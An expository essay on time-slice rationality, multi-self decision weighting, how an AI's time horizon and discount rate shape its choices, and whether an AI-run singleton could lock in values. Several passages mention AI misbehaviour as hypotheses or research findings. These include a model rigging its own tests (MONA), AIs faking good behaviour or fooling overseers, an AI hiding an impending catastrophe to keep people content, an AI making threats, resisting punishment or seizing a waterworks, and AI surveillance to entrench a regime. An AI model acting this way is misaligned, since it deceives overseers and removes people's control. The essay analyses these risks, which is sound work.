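A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two people. On this view, rationality applies to the agent at a moment. Sarah Moss, who defends a similar view, holds that what is rational for you at a given time depends entirely on your mental states at that time.

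Hedden's case rests partly on puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a person splits into two, each with all the original's memories. If rationality required people to keep to their past plans, we would have to work out which of the two was the original before saying what either should do. But it seems enough to ask what each believes and wants now. Hedden also argues that what is rational for someone should depend on their present perspective, which doesn't include beliefs and plans they have forgotten.

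The time-slice view rejects diachronic norms, which *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines as rules that someone can break over time without breaking any rule that applies at a single moment. Time-consistency is such a rule, and the diner with the two-evening window breaks it by dropping Sunday's plan. On this view, there are two coherent diners who disagree, and neither has made a mistake. A moving-window agent is then a series of coherent agents, each with its own short deadline.

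The main objection to the time-slice view is that it gives no grounds for criticising predictable self-defeat. It does give grounds for criticising the naive two-step agent, which waits forever for the growing prize. At step 100 the agent may remember 99 occasions when it wrongly expected its next self to take the prize. If it still expects this, it is ignoring evidence it has now, which is irrational at that moment. The sophisticated agent is harder to criticise, because it predicts its later selves correctly and can still settle for less than its first two selves would both have preferred.

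A defender of the time-slice view can compare an agent's earlier and later selves to two people who compete for the same fish and both end up worse off, since a group can do badly without anyone in it being irrational. But one person can make a resolution in a way that two strangers can't, and people ordinarily criticise those who abandon their resolutions whenever it suits them. On the time-slice view, the later self has reason to keep the earlier self's resolution only if its own current beliefs and preferences give it that reason.

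Ferrero (2014) describes how an agent can be steady without a separate rule requiring it. If its reasons for doing something on Friday stay the same all week, then being rational at each moment is enough to keep its intention the same. This works for an agent with a fixed deadline and unchanging information, but not for the moving-window agent, whose reasons change as its window moves.

Other critics argue that at least some rules must extend over time. *A Reply to the Synchronist* defends rules for processes such as reasoning, which can't happen in an instant, and argues that Hedden's objections don't affect them. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a requirement to fill in the details of incomplete plans. Someone who plans to spend June in Italy, for example, must eventually decide how to get there. Neither proposal obviously forbids agents from changing their plans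 when their preferences change.

Even if rationality applies only at a moment, later selves may have moral ties to earlier ones. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that we would be responsible for most of our past actions even if each agent lasted only a few seconds, because people can be responsible for actions they didn't perform.

### Decisions that count several selves

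Pettigrew treats a person as a collective, made up of past, present and future selves whose values may differ. When the person has to decide, each self's utility for an outcome gets a weight, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average. (Where the outcome is uncertain, it is the expected average that counts.)

In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri is choosing between careers as a police officer and a conservation officer. She values independence enough to prefer conservation work. But people often come to share the values of their profession, so if she joins the police she expects to like that life more than she would ever like conservation. With one past, one present and one future self, Pettigrew's numbers for police work are 2, 2 and 18, and for conservation they are 6, 6 and 6. Police work wins if the future self has more than a quarter of the total weight. If the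 past and future selves share equally whatever weight the present self doesn't take, the results are:

| Present self's share | Each other self's share | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 7.3 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3/5 | 1/5 | 5.2 | 6 |

Aneri should therefore join the police if her present self has less than half the weight, and choose conservation if it has more.

Giving all of a person's selves equal weight rewards people for changing their values to suit their circumstances. Suppose someone's past, present and future selves each value an unjust society at 1 and a reformed one at 2. If the person could instead train their future self to value the unjust society at more than 4, equal weights would favour the training over reform. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, so he gives extra weight to the present self and to other selves whose values on the matter are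 close to the present self's. Nearer selves will then often count for more, but only because their values have usually changed less.

The extra weight moves from self to self as time passes, so preferences can shift as they do with a moving window. Pettigrew accepts this. Giving every self a fixed, equal weight would prevent these shifts, and it would also lead the agent that never takes the growing prize to take it. Suppose that agent lasts for ten steps, and each of its selves cares equally about its own step and the next. Their weights add up to 1 for step 1, 2 for each of steps 2 to 10, and 1 for step 11. An agent that always used these totals would take the prize at step 10 and get 10/11. But each self's view would make up only a tenth of the sum it had to act on, and Pettigrew thinks that people who decided this way would feel alienated from their own choices.

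Past selves can have a claim too. Pettigrew argues that a self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by earlier selves owes it to them to give some weight to what they wanted, as long as they didn't make those sacrifices expecting to be repaid. If selves endure a thousand years of hardship for their successors, the successors can't give them the pleasures they missed, but they can honor this claim by pursuing some of what those selves cared about.

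A self can also use a later one purely as a tool. The blog post *Time in Machine Metaethics* tells of John, who wants to murder Bill but expects a visit from the thought police in the morning. He meditates until he believes that Bill is a superhuman friend who enjoys catching bricks with his head. John passes the inspection, drops a brick on Bill from a roof, and is confused and unhappy from then on. The first John gets what he wanted through a second John who wished Bill no harm. According to the post, it makes no sense to ask whether John as a whole is happy with his decisions. Pettigrew's method could give an answer, but the answer would depend on the weight given to the second John.

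The post raises the further problem that an AI that keeps improving itself may have to predict a later version's decisions without knowing what that version will have learned. The post speculates that before each update, the AI might pause to prove that its successor won't do anything unwarranted and will be able to predict the versions after it without an endless regress. An AI that can't predict what its successors will value can't include their values in Pettigrew's average, however much weight it wants to give them.

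## Which span of time an AI's utility should cover

A designer who chooses an AI's horizon also chooses how it will treat other people's futures. Suppose a factory tells an AI to get rid of some waste by Friday. The AI can bury the waste in cheap drums, which will later leak and do 100 units of harm, or it can spend 1 extra unit on safe disposal. It will choose safe disposal only if it gives the leak a weight above 1%.

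| The AI's weights | Leak in 1 year | Leak in 50 years | Leak in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline on Friday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halving every day | about 10^−110 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Falling by 5% a year | 0.95 | 0.077 | about 5 × 10^−23 |
| Human-like (hyperbolic, κ = 0.013 a day) | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Undiscounted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two AIs bury the waste. The third pays to prevent any leak in the next 90 years or so, and the human-like one pays to prevent any leak in the next 21. Only the AI that doesn't discount the future protects people a thousand years from now, but it may neglect the present. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, discounted future welfare by just 0.1% a year. The economist Partha Dasgupta calculated that the same reasoning would require people to save 97.5% of their income.

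A deadline may do less damage than the table suggests. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised researchers who would give an AI a horizon of a thousand years, because such an AI would let the galaxy explode in year 1,001. Someone replied that people don't want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, so an AI that served their wishes until year 1,000 would prevent the explosion. This works if the AI's goal includes what people want for the future, but an AI whose goal covers only how they feel before the deadline could keep them content by not telling them about the explosion.

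### Exponential weights in an expanding civilisation

Weights that fall by a few per cent a year look like a reasonable compromise. But by the argument that Phil Goetz made in 2011, in *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, they remove the far future from an agent's decisions almost completely, and not only in the flat galaxy of Goetz's model. In three dimensions, settlers who spread in every direction at the speed of light occupy, after t years, a sphere whose volume is proportional to t³. If a given region of space can hold only so much value, and the weights halve every ten years, the value of year t, as seen from the start, is proportional to

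t³ × 2^(−t/10).

In year t the sphere grows by a proportion of about 3/t, while the weights shrink by about 7%. The growth is faster at first, but 3/t keeps falling, and the weighted value peaks near year 43. By year 500 it is about one 36-billionth of the peak. The first century contains about 91% of the total value over all time, and the first two centuries contain 99.95%. Even in a space with ten dimensions, the peak would come at year 144.

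A fast-thinking AI would be even more short-sighted if it discounted by its own subjective time. At a hundred times human speed, the weights would halve every five weeks and the peak would come after about 158 days. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so such an AI would have almost no reason to leave the solar system. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that an AI that discounts only the time it experiences can get around this by switching itself off while others settle the galaxy and waking up once it is full.

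An exponential discounter would hardly mind if life stayed on one planet and eventually died out there. Goetz saw a few exceptions, such as a loophole in physics that allows exponential expansion, or knowledge that increases the value of each star exponentially forever.

Many readers took this as a refutation of exponential discounting, since people do care what happens in fifty years. Goetz replied that people's feelings about the future are poor evidence of their values, because few act on them, and that every other way of discounting is inconsistent. The second point is mistaken because, as Rasmusen (2008) argues in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, inconsistency comes from measuring time from a moving present, not from the shape of the discount curve. Yudkowsky commented on the post that rational agents can care about whatever they like. The arithmetic is right, but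 it shows what an AI would give up under one set of weights, and consistency does not require a designer to choose those weights.

### Interest rates and concern for later people

Goetz took the ten-year halving time from the returns that investors earn. The relevance of such returns to how much later people matter was already in dispute in 2008, when Yudkowsky argued against any discounting of welfare. Yudkowsky accepted that money loses value through inflation, that investments have alternatives and that a catastrophe may destroy what people save. But it seemed to him pure discrimination to say that clean water for a poor family matters 5% more this year than for a similar family next year. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, saving one person from torture today would justify letting 168 people be tortured a century from now.

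The same weights, extended backwards, make people in the past enormously important. Giordano Bruno, whom the Inquisition burned in 1600, would have counted as much as about 1.2 billion people living in 2008. Shulman concluded that an AI with this discount rate would have a nearly infinite incentive to use everything it had to try to build a time machine. Even a one-in-a-million chance of rescuing Bruno would be worth more than 1,200 lives. Goetz suggested discounting by distance from the present in both directions. That removes the incentive, but an event's weight then rises as it approaches and falls as it recedes, so an agent that could reach the past might reverse its plans.

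The economist Robin Hanson defended discount rates. He argued that people's behaviour shows how little they care about distant times, so we don't need a time machine to find out. Many of our ancestors wanted later generations to remember and revere them, and we mostly don't, though we could. Hanson concluded that people at different times have a real conflict of interest and should look for deals. For example, we might invest for our descendants in return for their honouring us.

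One can accept Hanson's description of people without building their indifference into an AI. Interest rates don't measure that indifference either. *Caring about the Distant Future* (Cowen 2007) sets out the economists' argument that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year because one can invest it, which involves no comparison between people's welfare. At 5% interest, $87 invested now grows to about $1,000 in fifty years. An AI that cared equally about all times might refuse to spend $100 today to prevent $1,000 of property damage in fifty years, since it could invest $87 and pay for the repairs. It could not treat a death the same way, because no payment makes up for a death.

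A reply to *Rationalists don't care about the future* described the difficulty as a choice between two hypotheses. Investors may intrinsically value later gains less, at a rate that happens to match the market's, or they may prefer early gains because these can grow. Both hypotheses predict the same investments today, but once growth slows, investors of the first kind would keep discounting at the old rate, while those of the second kind would become more patient. Goetz's argument most needs a discount rate for his sphere, where growth has slowed and a rate taken from today's markets is least reliable.

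The charge of discrimination is not decisive either. In *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, Mogensen points out that a person can have reason to care more about someone close to them without thinking that person has higher moral status. Mogensen argues for discounting because a community has stronger duties to its nearer descendants than to remote ones. An AI has no such descendants, so it could have this reason to discount only through the people it acts for. An AI that acts for one country's present citizens might have it, but one that acts for everybody who will ever live could not.

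### Whether machines should copy human impatience

An AI could take its discount rates from people. In an online exchange, one commenter proposed that an AI should learn them from its human models and adjust them as lifespans changed, partly because a mismatch would make threats possible. Suppose people value each year's welfare at 95% of the year before, and an AI values human welfare at 50% of the year before. If it threatens to do 100 units of harm in ten years, people lose about 60 by their weights, and the AI loses about 0.1 by its own. It can therefore afford to carry out the threat. An AI that is more patient than people has a different threat. If it holds back a benefit of 100 for ten years, people lose about 40 and the AI loses nothing. (In either case, it has no motive to threaten anyone unless it wants something besides human welfare.)

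Another reason the same commenter wanted a steep discount rate was that people can't control very patient agents through trade. Suppose two agents with logarithmic utility start with the same wealth and earn the same return, but one discounts by 5% a year and the other by 1%. The first spends 5% of its wealth each year and the second 1%, so after a century the second is about 62 times as rich. An impatient AI would spend its income and have to keep earning more.

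A second commenter thought that controlling an AI by trade was hopeless because the AI would soon have all the bargaining power. Rewards and punishments would also fail, since a superintelligence would find a way to stop people from punishing it. This commenter wanted AIs to be as far-sighted as possible, because they could make up for governments that often look no further than the next election. The commenter argued that nobody would tell a weather service to shorten its computer's three-month forecasts to better reflect human values.

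The weather example confuses predicting the future with caring about it. A forecasting computer can look three months ahead without caring about anything, and an AI that copied human impatience could still warn people about a drought. The second commenter's better argument was that an AI that wants for people what they want for themselves will already apply their discounting to their welfare, without needing a discount rate of its own. If they would hate to wait ten years for something, the AI counts that against making them wait. This removes the mismatch that made the threats possible, at least for people who are alive to say what they want.

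Copying the human curve exactly would also have odd results. With hyperbolic weights, the value of year t in the expanding sphere is proportional to t³/(1 + κt), which grows roughly as t² and never peaks. If an AI fixed this curve to calendar dates, almost all of its utility would lie in the remote future, yet it would still bury drums that leak in fifty years.

Some human impatience may be a belief about danger. Peter Sozou showed that an agent that doesn't know how dangerous its world is will discount in a roughly hyperbolic way. Suppose the yearly risk of losing a future reward is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The agent discounts the first year by 5.5% but the fifty-first by only about 1.1%, because a reward that lasts fifty years is probably in the safer kind of world. If evolution gave people such a discount curve, the curve reflects the dangers their ancestors faced. An AI with better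 information about present dangers should use that information instead of copying the human curve.

### Letting the present and the future bargain

One reply to *Rationalists don't care about the future* rejected the idea that a single agent should weigh the present against the future. It proposed instead a population of agents with different goals who bargain over their differences. For example, Alice loves ballet and Bob loves nature, and each would give their whole charity budget to that one cause. When they marry, they split their donations between the two. A single maximiser would have no reason to split a small donation, but splitting it is a sensible result of bargaining.

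The same could happen between generations. Suppose generation X can preserve something that will matter a great deal to generation Z, but X discounts the future, so it has little reason to do so. Z has some power over generation Y, because Z's work will pay for Y's pensions, and Y has power over X. Through this chain, X can come to act as if it cared about Z. X will never sacrifice everything for Z, because it preserves things only in exchange for something it wants.

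The reply suggested the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, which chooses the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains. Suppose a present party and a future party must divide 10 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the present party gets x, the product is

x × (10 − x),

which is largest when x is 5. Now let every saved unit grow to 1,000 before the future party uses it. The product becomes 1,000 times larger for every x, and 5 is still the best split. A single agent that added up the two benefits would save all 10 units. Bargaining therefore prevents the endless postponement that troubles undiscounted agents, however fast savings grow.

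It does this by making shares depend on power. If the present party could keep 6 units without any agreement, the bargain would give it 8 and leave 2 for the future. People a thousand years from now can offer us nothing, so they would get nothing unless an unbroken chain of generations bargained on their behalf. Hanson's deals across time have a similar weakness, because we can't make our descendants keep their side. The deals may also be worth little to us. A commenter thought most people already value leaving money to their descendants far more than being remembered by them, so a promise of being remembered would add little.

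### Combining patient and impatient goals

An AI might instead serve several goals at once by adding up their rewards. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that this can fail even when every goal is consistent by itself. Pitis's example is an agent that can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

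| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same four values and plays again. If it never learns from this, it ends up with the worst plan in the table. An agent with either goal alone would keep to its plans, because each goal has geometric weights. This agent reverses its plans because the sum of those weights is not geometric.

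Pitis proves that no formula for a simple reward solves the problem in general. The combined preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, be time-consistent, and rank two plans equally whenever every separate goal does. If the first goal ranks two plans equally and the second does not, only the second goal determines the choice between them, so the combined agent must discount as the second goal does. The same reasoning with another pair of plans shows that it must also discount as the first goal does. Both can be true only if the two discount factors are equal.

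Letting rewards depend on the past solves this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing for one more day and then always working is now worth 2.68, while working every day is worth 2.70, so the agent works as planned. It needs to remember only one extra number for each goal.

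This makes the agent consistent by giving its first day's preferences control over all later ones. The impatient goal also soon loses its influence, and after ten days play has less than 0.3% of the weight of work. Shulman had described a similar policy that present people might want to commit to, which would favour their own generation and give much more even weight to everyone after it. Later people might not want to be bound by it.

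Pitis therefore suggests "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually forgets old preferences. At each step it mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones, in proportions η and 1 − η. Pitis tried this on an agent that slowly comes to value an occasional day of play. With η at 0, the agent ignores its past, plays for five days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 to its first self. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. The agent is no longer perfectly consistent, but this schedule is worth 3.105 to its first self, about 3% below the maximum of 3.2, and its later selves get the life they have come to prefer.

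For an AI that serves people with different degrees of patience, this is a more promising compromise than averaging their discount rates. Someone still has to choose η and each person's starting weight.

### How much short-term systems can do

These difficulties matter less if AIs with short-term goals can do most of what people want. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that they can. A short-term goal, in their sense, is one whose result people can judge on its own, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a won game of chess. Running a company for a decade is a long-term goal, because people can't tell whether a strategy is good until they have seen its results. Barak and Edelman doubted that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

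Barak and Edelman's main reason was that intelligence helps less as the future gets harder to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, a forecaster with measurements a thousand times more accurate can forecast only about 20 days further ahead. They also cited Swedish army entrance tests, on which engineers, lawyers and doctors tended to outscore chief executives and politicians. One critic answered that companies choose leaders for several qualities, which lowers the leaders' average on any one quality, so greater intelligence could still be a large advantage. Another pointed out that wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time without turning into unpredictable noise.

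The argument about forecasts also leaves out the advantage of patience. The patient investor became 62 times richer than its rival because it cared more about later wealth, even though its forecasts were no better. A firm run by a patient AI might gain on its competitors in the same way.

Barak and Edelman also doubted that short-term training would produce long-term schemes. A language model could write "blah" ten times, accept low scores, and then earn high scores forever because the next "blah" would be easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this because its training scored each word separately. In the programming experiment with MONA, the model rigged its own tests only when the reward for writing them included later rewards, which supports Barak and Edelman's view.

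The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a study of whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, is less confident that developers will stop at short-term goals. A customer may want their company to be as profitable as possible in a year, and developers will want to sell an AI that pursues this. Safety training also favours longer-term goals. If a user asks for help building a bomb, developers want the AI to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. They also don't want it to finish today's task in a way that poisons the drinking water in a century. All of this requires an AI to care about what happens well after its current task ends, though not about the galaxies trillions of years from now.

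Carlsmith nevertheless agrees with much of Barak and Edelman's case. Short-horizon AIs could look for bugs, run experiments and write research papers, including on AI safety. They could even help with long-term goals. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. You can't think of a plan, but you can recognise good next steps. An AI that cares only about your approval of its latest suggestion will suggest steps that lead there. If it learns to fool you, you are likely to get plans that look good but fail, which is better than getting plans for taking power. Carlsmith allows that some tasks may be too hard for people to check, and that companies may find it more profitable to train AIs on long-term goals directly.

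The evidence from 2026 fits Barak and Edelman's prediction about where AI would be most useful first, since agents have improved quickly on research and software tasks that someone can check when they are done. But one of their supporting claims looks weaker. They expected training to become exponentially harder as rewards became more distant, because any step might lead to a dead end. If 1% of steps did, about 37% of attempts would avoid a dead end for 100 steps, and about one in 23,000 would for 1,000 steps. The agents' progress suggests that dead ends are rarer than this in software, or that agents can usually back out of them.

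This progress doesn't test the claim about chief executives, because none of the tasks takes years. It also doesn't contradict Carlsmith, because even short tasks come with long-term requirements. Someone who gives an agent a six-hour programming job, for example, wants the program to still be secure next year.

A designer could meet these requirements by giving an AI a deadline for what it tries to achieve and a much longer span for the harm it must avoid causing. The wording of the second part matters, because an AI that must make poisoned water as unlikely as possible over the next century always has more to do, and might start by taking over the waterworks. If the AI must only refuse to do the poisoning, it can comply by choosing the safe disposal and stopping on Friday. It would do nothing about anyone else's drums, so people would still have to protect the water from those for the rest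 of the century.

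## Whether a singleton would be slow to change

People can usually replace an AI whose horizon turns out to be wrong, unless the AI has become more powerful than everyone else. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

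The agency in a singleton may be a government, an AI, or a moral code that tells people to favour others who follow it, once enough people enforce the code that everyone benefits from joining. A singleton doesn't have to be a single mind, as Bostrom (1998) had already noted in an email. It may contain an enormous number of agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large bureaucracy, though he thinks one might be stable forever.

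Being slow to change values is different from being slow to act. A machine could enforce the same constitution for a million years and still shut down a failing power station within a millisecond. Conversely, a galactic parliament could change its values every session, but news of each change would take tens of thousands of years to reach its provinces. Fixed values also don't imply an unchanging world, since a constitution that requires elections every four years will produce many different governments.

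### Preserving values on purpose

Regimes that were meant to last forever have failed because leaders died, supporters deserted, technology changed or enemies invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to remove all these causes. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and they call a feature of the world locked in once its long-run future is much less uncertain. They argue that lock-in would be feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to bring it about.

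The Bible preserves too little of its writers' thinking for us to know what they would have said about a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a computer emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders. The institution could start a fresh copy whenever a hard question came up. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

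Digital error correction would keep the stored mind intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and that once a year a machine compares all the copies and restores the majority version. A given bit then has about 3 chances in a trillion of going wrong each year if there are three copies, and about 1 in 10^28 if there are nine. With nine copies, a mind of 10^15 bits could last a billion years with about a one-in-8,000 chance of even one wrong bit, and two more copies would be enough for a trillion years. This assumes that errors in different copies are independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that no single earthquake or meteorite could destroy them all.

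Error correction protects what an institution stores, but AIs that run a world also have to learn, and what they learn may change what they want. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and an AGI's values may be similar. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting AIs to a tested state, having less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones, and putting important decisions to many copies that receive the evidence in different orders. A majority vote protects only against random drift. If each of 101 copies had an independent 10% chance of drifting, a majority would almost never drift, but an argument that persuades one copy may persuade them all. A very cautious institution could refuse to hear such arguments, or even halt philosophy and technological progress so that its AIs never faced a case its founders hadn't considered.

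An institution that already dominated the world could also protect itself from disasters and rebels. Asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions threaten all of humanity mainly because their dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power. To guard against rebels, the institution could have AIs watch everyone. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that probably match a human brain, so one AI watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that so much watching would be necessary, because it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

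They consider the claims about memory and outside threats solid. They are less certain that people could build loyal AIs and keep them loyal, because they can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, where a society could stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they are fairly confident that the probability is at least 20%. A powerful alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources or a physical event that disrupted the whole universe could still end that stability.

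A regime wouldn't need all these protections at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each term. It would have a 12% chance of surviving twenty terms, which would total about ten million years because each term is twice as long as the last. If the risk halved with each term, the chance that it would never lose power would be about 81%.

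### Reasons to expect drift

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, answered an earlier version of MacAskill's case by pointing out that an agent can live forever without wanting the same things forever. Firms, cities and nations can outlast all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Although software doesn't age, it rots, meaning that it gradually works less well.

These examples show that immortality isn't enough to prevent change, but they are weaker evidence against the specific measures in *AGI and Lock-in*. Firms change partly because new people join them, while a machine institution could keep using the same minds. Software usually degrades because the hardware and programs around it change, so an institution could prevent this by keeping them the same. Society would then stagnate, and if that happened too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the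 Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

Immortal rulers might make less difference than people expect. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues cite, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. This suggests that loyal AI supporters and the absence of foreign enemies would matter more than a long life. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* gives more weight to the possibility of immortal dictators. Its author strongly suspects that the effects of present actions will fade over centuries, but grants that AGI might make some of them last.

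*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) rates lock-in this century at least as likely as human extinction. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replied that an AGI would keep gathering evidence, which might change its concepts. For example, an AI with the goal of protecting democracy might keep that goal word for word but come to mean something different by "democracy". Comparing the AI with a stored original might reveal the change, but only if the original could understand the new situation without its own concepts shifting too.

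The same reader noted that rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, and that random choices could eventually end a lock-in. Tiny risks do add up over time, so to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a regime must keep its yearly risk of collapse or drift below about one in ten million. But an AI could randomise some choices, such as its patrol routes, without randomising whether it keeps its constitution. It could also require thousands of copies to agree before it did anything irreversible.

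### The absence of rivals

Competitors can change a society even when its rulers want it to stay the same. For a time Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is an example. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. In future, digital minds that compete for work might evolve to care about little besides work.

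Assadi sees three possible ways to stop competition from continually changing the world: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a defensive advantage so great that a society can ignore its competitors. Someone who thinks all three unlikely should expect the changes to continue. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that cooperation fails in that case, and a 70% chance that the defensive advantage is too small if both are missing. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 21%, provided nothing else could prevent one and humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AIs first.

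A singleton can ignore a practice that would make it stronger, because no competitor will adopt the practice and overtake it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives this as one reason the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time. The lack of competitors also removes a means of correction. Bostrom notes that when one state among many stagnates, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can copy a more successful neighbour. None of this can happen to a singleton, although a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself.

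A singleton's values could still change without rivals. Competition also punishes states that drift into incompetence, and a singleton could drift a long way before anything stopped it. MacAskill grants that a world dictator might reflect at length or give up power, but expects less reflection from someone who never has to answer an opponent.

A singleton could also break up, and competition would then resume. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even one that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time life has left on Earth. If complex life has one to two billion years left, the fraction is between 0.05% and 0.1%. An agent that gave equal weight to all those years would see such a government as brief, even though it would seem permanent to anyone living under it.

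### Distance and delay

Even a singleton that wants to change can't do so everywhere at once. No signal travels faster than light, which takes about half a second to cross a body the size of Jupiter and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would experience half a second as nearly six days. If it filled a computer the size of Jupiter, its parts would have to make most decisions separately or spend most of their time waiting for one another.

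In a galaxy, the delay would affect the constitution as well as daily business. Suppose a capital at the centre needs every province's consent to amend the constitution. Its proposal would take 50,000 years to reach the edge, the last answers would take 50,000 years to return, and the result would take another 50,000 to go out. The provinces would therefore need the authority to act on their own in an emergency. If an attacker crossed the galaxy at 99% of the speed of light, the far side would have only about 1,000 years' warning, which is enough time to prepare but not to consult the capital.

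Delegation works only if the distant parts keep the same values. Finnveden and colleagues think this is possible, because each expedition could carry an error-corrected copy of the original values, and rules fixed in advance could settle differences when two branches met. They tentatively suggest that a very complex goal would be easier to keep stable with a central interpreter, but that would be little help to a colony that had to wait thousands of years for an answer. A civilisation that only wanted to survive the end of the Earth could avoid most of this difficulty by staying in a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages would take a few years.

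With enough colonies, some will almost certainly drift from their original values, even if drift is very rare. If each of a billion colonies has a separate one-in-a-million chance of drifting, about a thousand will. The consequences depend on whether it is easier to attack a star system or to defend one. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that defence would be much easier. In that case, the loyal colonies couldn't correct the others, and no single agency would control the galaxy any longer. If attack were easier, loyal colonies could restore the original values by force, but a colony that had drifted might also conquer its neighbours. Either way, colonies that had come to value expansion above everything else could claim most of the remaining empty space, and the competition that the singleton had ended would return at its frontier.

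### A singleton that revises itself

Founders may not want their values to last unchanged. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Only the procedure for making changes would then be permanent, and policy could change as quickly as people changed their minds. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses about a good future, because they may contain errors that nobody can yet see.

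A stable world government can reduce the risk of extinction and still lower the expected value of the future. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioweapons this century from 1% to zero, but also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future without this government is worth 100 if humanity survives, rejecting the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. Among other safeguards, they suggest that major treaties should expire unless governments renew them.

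Reflection might also undo a lock-in that the founders intended. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if every institution that thought hard enough about ethics reached the same conclusions, only those that refused to think about some questions could keep different values. But refusing may be easy, because, as MacAskill and Assadi point out, a dictator who expected to find moral arguments persuasive could avoid hearing them.

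### How the horizon affects stability

Stability is extremely valuable to a singleton that doesn't discount the future and values extra resources as much as its first ones. Finnveden and colleagues reason that such a singleton would care mainly about how well it used the resources of space, nearly all of which it could reach only later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a singleton values each year in power at 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing power each year. Its expected total value is then about 1,000. If it devotes a tenth of its resources to stability, each year is worth only 0.9, but the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 and the expected total rises to about 9,000.

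| Span it cares about | Expected value without the spending | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.96 | 9.00 |
| 240 years | 213 | 213 |
| 1,000 years | 632 | 857 |
| A million years | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The spending is worthwhile only if the singleton cares about what happens beyond roughly the next 240 years. A singleton with such a long horizon therefore has reason to keep its values fixed, unless it doubts that they are right. It also has reason to settle distant stars, which would make it slower to act as a whole. Its local parts could still act quickly, except when it would benefit from saving resources for later.

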